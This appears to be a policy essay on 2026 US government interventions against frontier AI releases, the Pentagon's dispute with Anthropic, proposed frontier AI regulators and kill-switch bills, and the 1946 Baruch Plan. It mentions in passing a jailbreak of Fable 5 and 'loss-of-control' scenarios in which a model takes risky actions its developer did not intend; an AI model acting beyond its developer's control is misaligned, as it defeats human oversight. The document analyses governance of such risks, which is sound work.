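People in other countries had no part in these decisions. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. Neither Britain nor France had chosen Lutnick, and neither had an international body to appeal to. The customer with staff in Canada had to sue in an American court.

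### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, the same day as the partial clearance of Mythos 5. It had planned to release the model widely, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, and Axios reported that the company considered the reviews unsustainable. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

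| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence | Required a licence | Made a request |
| When | Three days after release | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use it in the meantime | No customers for two weeks, then more than 100 approved US organisations | No customers | A small group of partners known to the government |
| Clearance | Partial on 26 June, full on 30 June | 30 June | Reported on 8 July |

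In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the executive order required, but did not publish it. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. In his view, the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Developers can technically refuse a government request, but they have all seen what happened to Anthropic.

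One official came close to agreeing with him, saying that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, Axios reported in June. That is hard to reconcile with the executive order's voluntary review.

Conner is probably right about models at that level, at least for the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 is better evidence for his view than Fable 5, because OpenAI delayed the launch after only a request. But this is one case, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to influence the final rules. VandeHei later reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which would settle the matter if confirmed.

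The administration's defence is that it faced a new danger and had to act fast. Fox Business cites multiple sources who said the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the executive order. Officials thought a company that campaigned on AI safety should have taken a warning about its own model more seriously. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce used the tools it had and could still write narrower rules. These points reasonably justify stopping a model for a few days while experts check it, but they do not explain why the framework that followed had to be secret.

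A formal licensing system would probably have been easier on developers in some ways, because they could expect published criteria, a deadline and a written decision to challenge in court. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Conner also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Several bills would provide at least some of these safeguards.

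Conner worries most about what an approver can do in secret. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could delay one company's model while approving a model from a competitor that the president's family had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner has no evidence of either.

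*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the related argument that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Conner similarly fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before letting a company release it. When Lutnick confirmed that the controls were over, he wrote that the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only its resistance to hackers, but the word could have a much broader meaning.

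Unclear rules could also make developers less open. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the order might discourage them from being transparent with the government about their models. Amazon's warning set off a shutdown that embarrassed a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion, so other companies that find a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell an official.

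### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Some observers saw the June order as punishment for a dispute that had begun months earlier. The Defense Department had used Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, according to the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its models.

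On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American business. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could not use them on Pentagon work either.

The Pentagon reasonably objected to Anthropic's terms. A military does not want a supplier deciding which lawful missions its software will support, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to make such decisions. But Hegseth could have bought from another company, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work almost immediately. By adding the label, he also restricted what other companies could buy.

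He relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases:

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply-chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Blocked the label temporarily on 26 March | Refused to suspend the label on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Found the label illegal in August | Upheld the label 2–1 on 25 September |
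| Position in November | A separate appeal over the March ruling began in April | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending |

The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the parallel label, so the Pentagon can go on removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will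 probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Did the customer influence the approver?

Hegseth was both the customer who wanted fewer limits on Claude and the official who decided whether to label its maker a supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the Washington majority, accepted the fear of Hegseth's department that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing things the department considered authorised. That is a real worry for anyone who depends on software in a war, but every developer that controls its own model could make such changes. If this ability makes a supplier a security risk, the risk is largely the customer's lack of full control, so an official who wants more control will tend to see more risk.

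The Pentagon also did not seem to believe that Anthropic's products were too dangerous to use, since its NSA was using Mythos within months of the label. In the department's defence, using a model to try to break into its own networks is less risky than building one into a weapon. Still, the California ruling is good evidence that the quarrel affected the decision, even though the Washington court found a legitimate reason for the parallel label.

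The evidence about the June export controls is much weaker. Several people involved in AI policy had publicly attacked Anthropic, including Sacks, who had called it "woke". Officials admitted that they did not trust the company. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, officials also did not restrict other models that had demonstrated the same abilities. The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, which had accepted a Pentagon contract.

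There are innocent explanations for that last difference. Fable 5 was already public when officials heard about the jailbreak, whereas OpenAI could still change its plans for GPT-5.6. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and relations had improved in April, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about Mythos. The government lifted the controls while the two sides were still in court. None of Anthropic's four published commitments gave the Pentagon the "any lawful use" terms it had wanted, which is hard to explain if the order was meant to get them.

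Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme case of national-security caution. Caution seems more likely to be the main motive, because the government also held back OpenAI's model two weeks later. The old quarrel with Anthropic may have made officials quicker to assume the worst, but nobody outside the government can check, because Lutnick did not explain in his letter what danger he had found or how he had assessed it.

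## Proposed US regulators and how they divide testing, blocking and use

The Commerce Department used an export law to stop Fable 5 and had no published safety standard. Over the rest of 2026, members of Congress, developers and think tanks proposed rules for such decisions. Any such rules have to settle who writes the safety standard, who tests models, who can block one, who reviews the block and who pays. Much less attention has gone to whether the people who test or block a model may also use it. Congress had passed none of the proposals by early December.

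### A regulator modelled on FINRA

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy summarise the plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for offering a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

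Both plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules under government supervision. With few exceptions, a firm that sells securities to the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA approves new firms before they open, writes rules of conduct, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A broker who loses a case can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

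In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body like FINRA probably cannot use so much government power unsupervised. An AI standards body that could bar a model from the market would face the same objection, so a government agency would probably have to confirm each block.

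FINRA does not trade shares for profit, so approval and use are already separate among stockbrokers. Few of its roughly 3,000 member firms could hurt it much by complaining about their fees, but if five frontier developers funded the AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. An examiner can also miss what lies outside its remit. FINRA inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA did not regulate.

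Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could work, but only if its designers first settle several problems. They compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones on its board, though critics worry that the public members gradually acquire conflicts of their own. Evaluators also need guaranteed access to models. Each developer now grants access at its discretion, one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. Allied governments may not accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. There is also no settled science of testing, so a certificate may be out of date as soon as a developer changes the system.

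Their most distinctive warning is that an AI evaluator would soon find abilities that spies want, whereas no FINRA inspection has ever produced a national-security asset. Its early access to every developer's models would also make it one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. The government would then have good reasons to classify its findings and bring in security staff. If the government handled this badly, the evaluator could become "a bespoke, intelligence-community subsidiary" without the protections that surround the real agencies. But if it kept the security agencies too far away, the country might first learn of a dangerous ability from an adversary.

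Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, so his warning doesn't come from reflexive distrust of intelligence agencies. Absorption seems the more likely of the two dangers in the United States, because the NSA's director already decides which models count as covered and few civilians can do the classified testing.

The three recommend separating the people who define "safe", the people who build testing tools and the people who evaluate models. AI companies would give no money to the first group. They would pay for shared tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. This would protect the standard from developers but do less to restrain a security agency, whose influence comes from its expertise and clearances.

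### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the bills, in the House on 23 July. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members of each party joined him. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees that day. The bill replaced a broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted some state laws for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with those laws.

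Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The developer's duties then depend on its size over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report serious incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit |
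| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

A developer has to pass both tests to reach a higher tier, so a company could spend billions on training, sell nothing and stay in the lowest tier. This gap is realistic, because Safe Superintelligence said at its founding in 2024 that it would release no product before superintelligence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, values the company at $32 billion. The commentary also welcomes the bill's shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is 72 hours instead of the 15 days in the June draft.

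A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, who would not have the kind of fixed term that protects the nuclear regulators Congress separated from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

The verifier judges whether a developer's precautions make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a loose test. A model that would bring benefits worth $50 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. The bill also does not require the verifier to consider whether the people who benefit are the same people who would suffer the damage.

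Under the bill, verifiers would get much better access than evaluators have now. A very large developer would have to give them access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the assessment would cover internal deployment as well as release. Verifiers would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, the company could remove evidence from the published account. The bill would still let a developer redact the public version, but the developer would have to describe the redactions, and the under secretary could review any that were excessive.

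The verifier could not block a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. The secretary could then suspend development, deployment or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this would work as follows:

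1. On a preliminary finding, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
2. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.
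4. Congress would receive every order.

Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. These rules would be a large improvement on the unexplained June order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not use export controls for that reason again, though it could still use them for others, such as espionage. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, which is longer than most leads companies hold over their competitors.

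In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes auditing of AI developers, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. She credited its auditing rules and narrower limits on state law but still wanted changes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate drafts

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Both were still proposals in December. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE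 KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

A developer without a working kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA, which has lost a third of its staff, would have to decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it suits that kind of emergency. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that it defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. A model that helps someone make a weapon because its developer sold it for that purpose would not fit this definition, although the bill covers some other emergencies. A kill switch works only on copies the developer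 can reach. If thieves take the weights, or an agency runs the model on its own classified network, ordering the developer to shut it down may have no effect.

Senators have been slower to agree. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were drafting a bill that would put AI companies under a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. That week, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The two senators' 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, an awkward choice because the department also builds the country's nuclear weapons. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework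 with a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic's requests to Congress changed during the year. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these dangers, and there would be protection against political favouritism.

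Anthropic's draft bill was weaker. Politico published it on 16 October, after the company circulated it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates said it did less than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

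A court is a sensible answer to the favouritism that Amodei feared, particularly for a company that the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act before a judge reviews the order, while Anthropic's draft puts the judge first. Going to a judge first is safer for a developer that has done nothing wrong, but slower when a model is already attacking other people's computers. The word "imminent", which both texts use, is also a problem. A model that would make it easier to build a biological weapon over the next two years is dangerous, but a judge might reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent.

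Amodei's essay of 30 November went further than either. He wanted a law requiring risk assessments, audits, tests, and evaluators working inside each company. He also proposed speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole. Such limits would regulate how fast AI improves, whereas the House bills deal with particular models that have become dangerous. He offered these proposals as an early outline. Enforcing a speed limit would require measuring how much of a developer's research AI is doing.

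### An evaluator that cannot block, and a regulator that can

OpenAI published its own blueprint in June. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release but could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. Khan (2026), in *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that this "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice. The developer's reputation and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for ordinary harms, but they are the weakest part of the design when the harm is catastrophic, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe.

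The blueprint also lets a developer go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. If developers submitted 20 models in a year and CAISI could finish only 12 evaluations, developers could release the other eight without one. The check would fail most often in the busiest periods, when several companies are racing to release models. Khan suggests giving an overworked evaluator a limited extension. OpenAI defends the rule by arguing that no single government office should stand between a company and the public, which Khan accepts as a legitimate value.

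She is also concerned about the standard itself. CAISI would write it with the developers, using measurements they supply. There is no agreed way yet to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, so whoever defines the benchmark for them decides in practice what counts as dangerous.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the government much more to do. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a regulator would set binding standards with advice from developers and never lower the level of safety those standards provide. From the start, government examiners would test models and check developers' practices. Private verifiers could help once enough good ones exist, but the government would always carry out some examinations itself. Only the government could impose penalties. The scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed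 it.

ARI's emergency power is a compromise between Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act. Senior officials could halt development, internal deployment or release immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An official could therefore stop a rogue system within minutes, but would have to persuade a judge to keep a competitor's product off the market for months. ARI would also make developers report how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change, which would provide the kind of figures Amodei's speed limits would need.

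In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI had earlier listed its minimum conditions for any federal law and objected that no law or proposal yet required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The FRONTIER Act at least tries to require this, although its test of adequacy is loose.

| Proposal | Writes the standard | Tests | Can block | Reviews a block | Pays for testing | May the tester or blocker use the model? |
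|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, if it follows FINRA | The body | The body, once joining is compulsory | A government agency, if it follows FINRA | Probably developers | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary | Hearing, then courts | Developers | Exempts risks from lawful federal activity |
| AI Kill Switch Act | CISA | Not a testing bill | Homeland security secretary | Courts, under general law | Not a testing bill | Homeland Security could also be a user |
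| Anthropic | Government (June) | Agency or private evaluators | Government (June); only through a court (October) | The same court (October) | Left open (June) | No stated bar (June) |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with developers | CAISI | Nobody | No block to review | Government | No stated bar |
| ARI's blueprint | Government regulator | Government, later joined by private verifiers | Senior officials, for 72 hours | A court | Government, later also developers through a fund | No stated bar |

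### Private evaluators as the third party

Several of these plans depend on private evaluators, who have no army or spy agency that could use the model. In that respect they are closer to neutral than any government body. But they need money and access to the models, and both come mostly from people with a stake in the result.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, and Congress's auditor would report on that independence every year. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if a client turned out to be unsafe and the verifier had not flagged the problem. A verifier that lost a client could still lose much of its income, since there are few others to replace it.

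ARI's plan has stronger safeguards against verifiers being lenient with developers. Developers' fees would go into a fund that the regulator runs, verifiers would rotate, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. That cap would have to be set carefully, because at 20% a verifier with no other work would need at least five clients, and Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in total. In the last phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk, and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review, so a lenient verifier could not count on going unnoticed.

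Some evaluators rely on donations instead of developers' fees. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. But donors also have interests, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of AI safety philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics of these evaluators' links to Anthropic expect them to find too little risk, at least in Claude. Other critics, including David Sacks, see the same network of donors and non-profits as committed to the view that AI is extremely dangerous. If they are right, these evaluators would tend to find too much risk.

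Neither charge shows that any particular test was wrong, but evaluators have given people reasons to question their tests. Epoch AI, a research group, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with money from OpenAI and gave the company access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. OpenAI said it had not trained on the problems, and Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. OpenAI may well have earned the score honestly, but outsiders had no good way to check.

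Liability is also disputed. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organisations would take the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. ARI would allow limited protection while the government examines the same models. It argues that verifiers should answer for their own negligence once private examinations become the main safeguard. That seems right, because the public would then have nothing else to rely on.

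Khan questions whether the country needs this market. The government accredits private assessors of cloud software because there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are about five frontier developers, so it could examine their models itself. This would remove the developers' money from the process, but it would return testing to a government whose security agencies want the models.

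### California's choice about outside verification

California already has a frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety policies and to report serious incidents to the state. They must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. The state can fine a developer that breaks the law, but SB 53 gives it no power to block a model.

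*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence before anyone writes stricter rules. The law leaves companies to manage the risks, because they know most about their models, and lets government bodies check what they claim. The state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and which incident reports to prioritize. These choices determine how much an outside auditor can check. A vague framework, for example, gives the auditor little to compare with a company's conduct.

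The report concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and a wider group of people who can verify what developers say. The state wants independent experts, but it is hiring from the same small group as the developers. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this implies that they did anything improper.

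If passed by Congress, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits and verification of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the laws it targets. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal testers have methods and staff, the country could spend years with neither state rules nor working federal testing.

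### The case against any approval agency

Sacks rejects the idea that a federal agency should approve AI models. He argues that American software companies got ahead because founders never needed Washington's permission, and that the country would lose its lead over China if developers had to wait for approval. He also thinks large developers would benefit from such a system, since they can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. He also worries that officials who can hold back a model can press its developer to change its output.

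The worry about regulatory capture is well founded. Khan finds the same risk in OpenAI's blueprint, and nuclear licensing has shown that a regulator can become too slow as well as too friendly to industry. The political danger is also real, and Conner fears it from the other side of politics.

But Sacks's position has become harder to defend since June. The United States had no approval agency, yet the government still took Fable 5 offline and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, with no published standard or deadline. His objections are therefore stronger against an approver with broad discretion than against a body that needs written reasons and a judge's agreement to stop a release. To be consistent, he would also have to oppose the informal blocks, but he defended the Fable 5 decision.

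### When a security agency wants the model for itself

Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into almost any computer network, and tests show it is too dangerous to release. A security agency asks for a copy and asks that nobody else get one. The agency may be right about the danger, or it may be exaggerating to keep software makers from using the model to fix flaws the agency wants to exploit.

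A standards body like the one Hassabis proposed could keep the model from the public, but it would have no authority over the agency. FINRA's system of appeals would not help much either, because only the developer would have standing to appeal, and it might prefer a large government contract to an appeal.

OpenAI's blueprint would not let the agency use CAISI to block the model, so the developer could refuse to supply the agency alone and release the model publicly. This would prevent needless secrecy but expose the public to any risks the model poses. If the developer agreed, CAISI might never carry out its compulsory evaluation, which applies before public release. Other assessors would still review the developer's internal deployments from time to time.

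The AI Kill Switch Act concerns systems that escape their developers' control, not models that an agency deliberately uses for hacking. The homeland security secretary would also have to consult the director of national intelligence, who oversees the agencies most likely to want such models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to justify keeping the model from everyone else, and the order would expire without a new finding. This protects well against exaggerated claims of danger, provided the developer is willing to contest the order. The bill does much less to limit the agency's own use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". An order can apply to particular people or purposes, so the secretary could ban public use and let the agency continue. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for national-security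 reasons can also postpone the public report on it, although the under secretary would still get a copy.

Anthropic's October draft would require the government to convince a judge before blocking a release. This makes it the hardest proposal for an agency to abuse when the developer objects, but if the developer agreed to keep the model secret, there would be no dispute for a judge to decide. ARI's blueprint comes closest to covering the agency's own use, because its duties apply to the model regardless of who uses it or where. But its examiners would work for the same government as the agency, and the blueprint does not explain how they would inspect a classified operation.

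All these plans rely on the developer to object, and it may have no reason to. Congress could address this by requiring any agency that uses a model the government has blocked for others to justify its use to a judge in writing, and to repeat that justification every few months. The review could be done in secret, as a special federal court already reviews requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance behind closed doors.

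## The Baruch Plan: one international authority to license and own atomic energy

The American proposals of 2026 can rely on Congress to write rules for AI and on courts to enforce them. Neither could have stopped other countries from building atomic bombs, so in 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would license atomic energy worldwide and own the most dangerous parts of it. The designers combined approval and control because they thought inspection would fail unless the authority also owned those parts.

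### Why inspection was not enough

In January 1946 the United Nations set up its own Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who later chaired the American AEC, led the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

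In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected relying mainly on inspectors to check that countries kept a promise not to build bombs. Producing atomic power involves many of the same steps as producing bomb material, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owner intended. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked.

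The consultants doubted that capable people would join an agency that only policed atomic energy, which they compared to a Prohibition squad. They also expected such an agency to fall behind the science, and inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle. Even honest governments might cheat, because a country that suspected its neighbour would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

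### An owner that also issues licences

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority instead, with a staff recruited from many countries. It would:

1. own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and do all the mining;
2. build and run the plants that separate uranium and the reactors that make plutonium;
3. do all research on atomic explosives;
4. license safer activities, such as small research reactors and some power stations, and inspect them lightly.

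The licensed reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would lease out after making it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one power station might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

Under international ownership, only the authority could lawfully mine uranium. Any other mine would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge what its owner planned to do with the ore. Ownership would also keep the authority's staff expert, since engineers who designed its reactors would know what to look for when they inspected someone else's.

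This is a strong argument for joining approval and control, and it applies to AI evaluators too. But the authority, like the American AEC, would have had to promote atomic energy as well as regulate it. The consultants expected the authority's own plants to generate about half of all atomic power, so it would have licensed its competitors. They worried about giving the authority too many functions but said little about this conflict.

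The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, on which the Baruch Plan was based, suggested that the Security Council might supervise the authority, much as committees of Congress supervise American agencies. The authority was not expected to defend its plants, because its guards could be little more than a token force. Instead, it would spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs. The plan therefore ultimately depended on rival governments deterring each other.

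### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how Baruch changed it. After mining executives objected to international ownership, he proposed that the authority have "dominion" over uranium, with controls that could vary from mine to mine. He was also more sceptical of denaturing.

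Baruch's main addition was punishment. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he called for "an international law with teeth in it". The offences would include possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against an offender, but Baruch wanted no veto in these cases. He warned that a country which seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left too little time for long debates.

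The Acheson and Lilienthal groups had unanimously opposed adding sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were unworkable in the politics of the time. They saw the plan as a warning system that would give other countries time to respond. They were probably right about sanctions, since punishing a great power could mean war, and abolishing its veto would not make reluctant governments fight. The United States had itself supported the veto when the UN was founded, because it would not let others order American troops into action.

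Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. But it would do so only after countries had agreed on a system of control, put it into effect successfully and set up punishments for violations.

### Gromyko reverses the order

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first. Countries would sign a convention against making or using them and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would pass laws to punish its own violators, while a committee studied how to make sure that everyone complied.

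Only the United States had bombs, so only it would have had to destroy any. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that earlier bans on weapons had failed, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who says that Gromyko's proposals "really constituted no plan at all" and were deliberately vague about control. In July, Gromyko clarified that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*).

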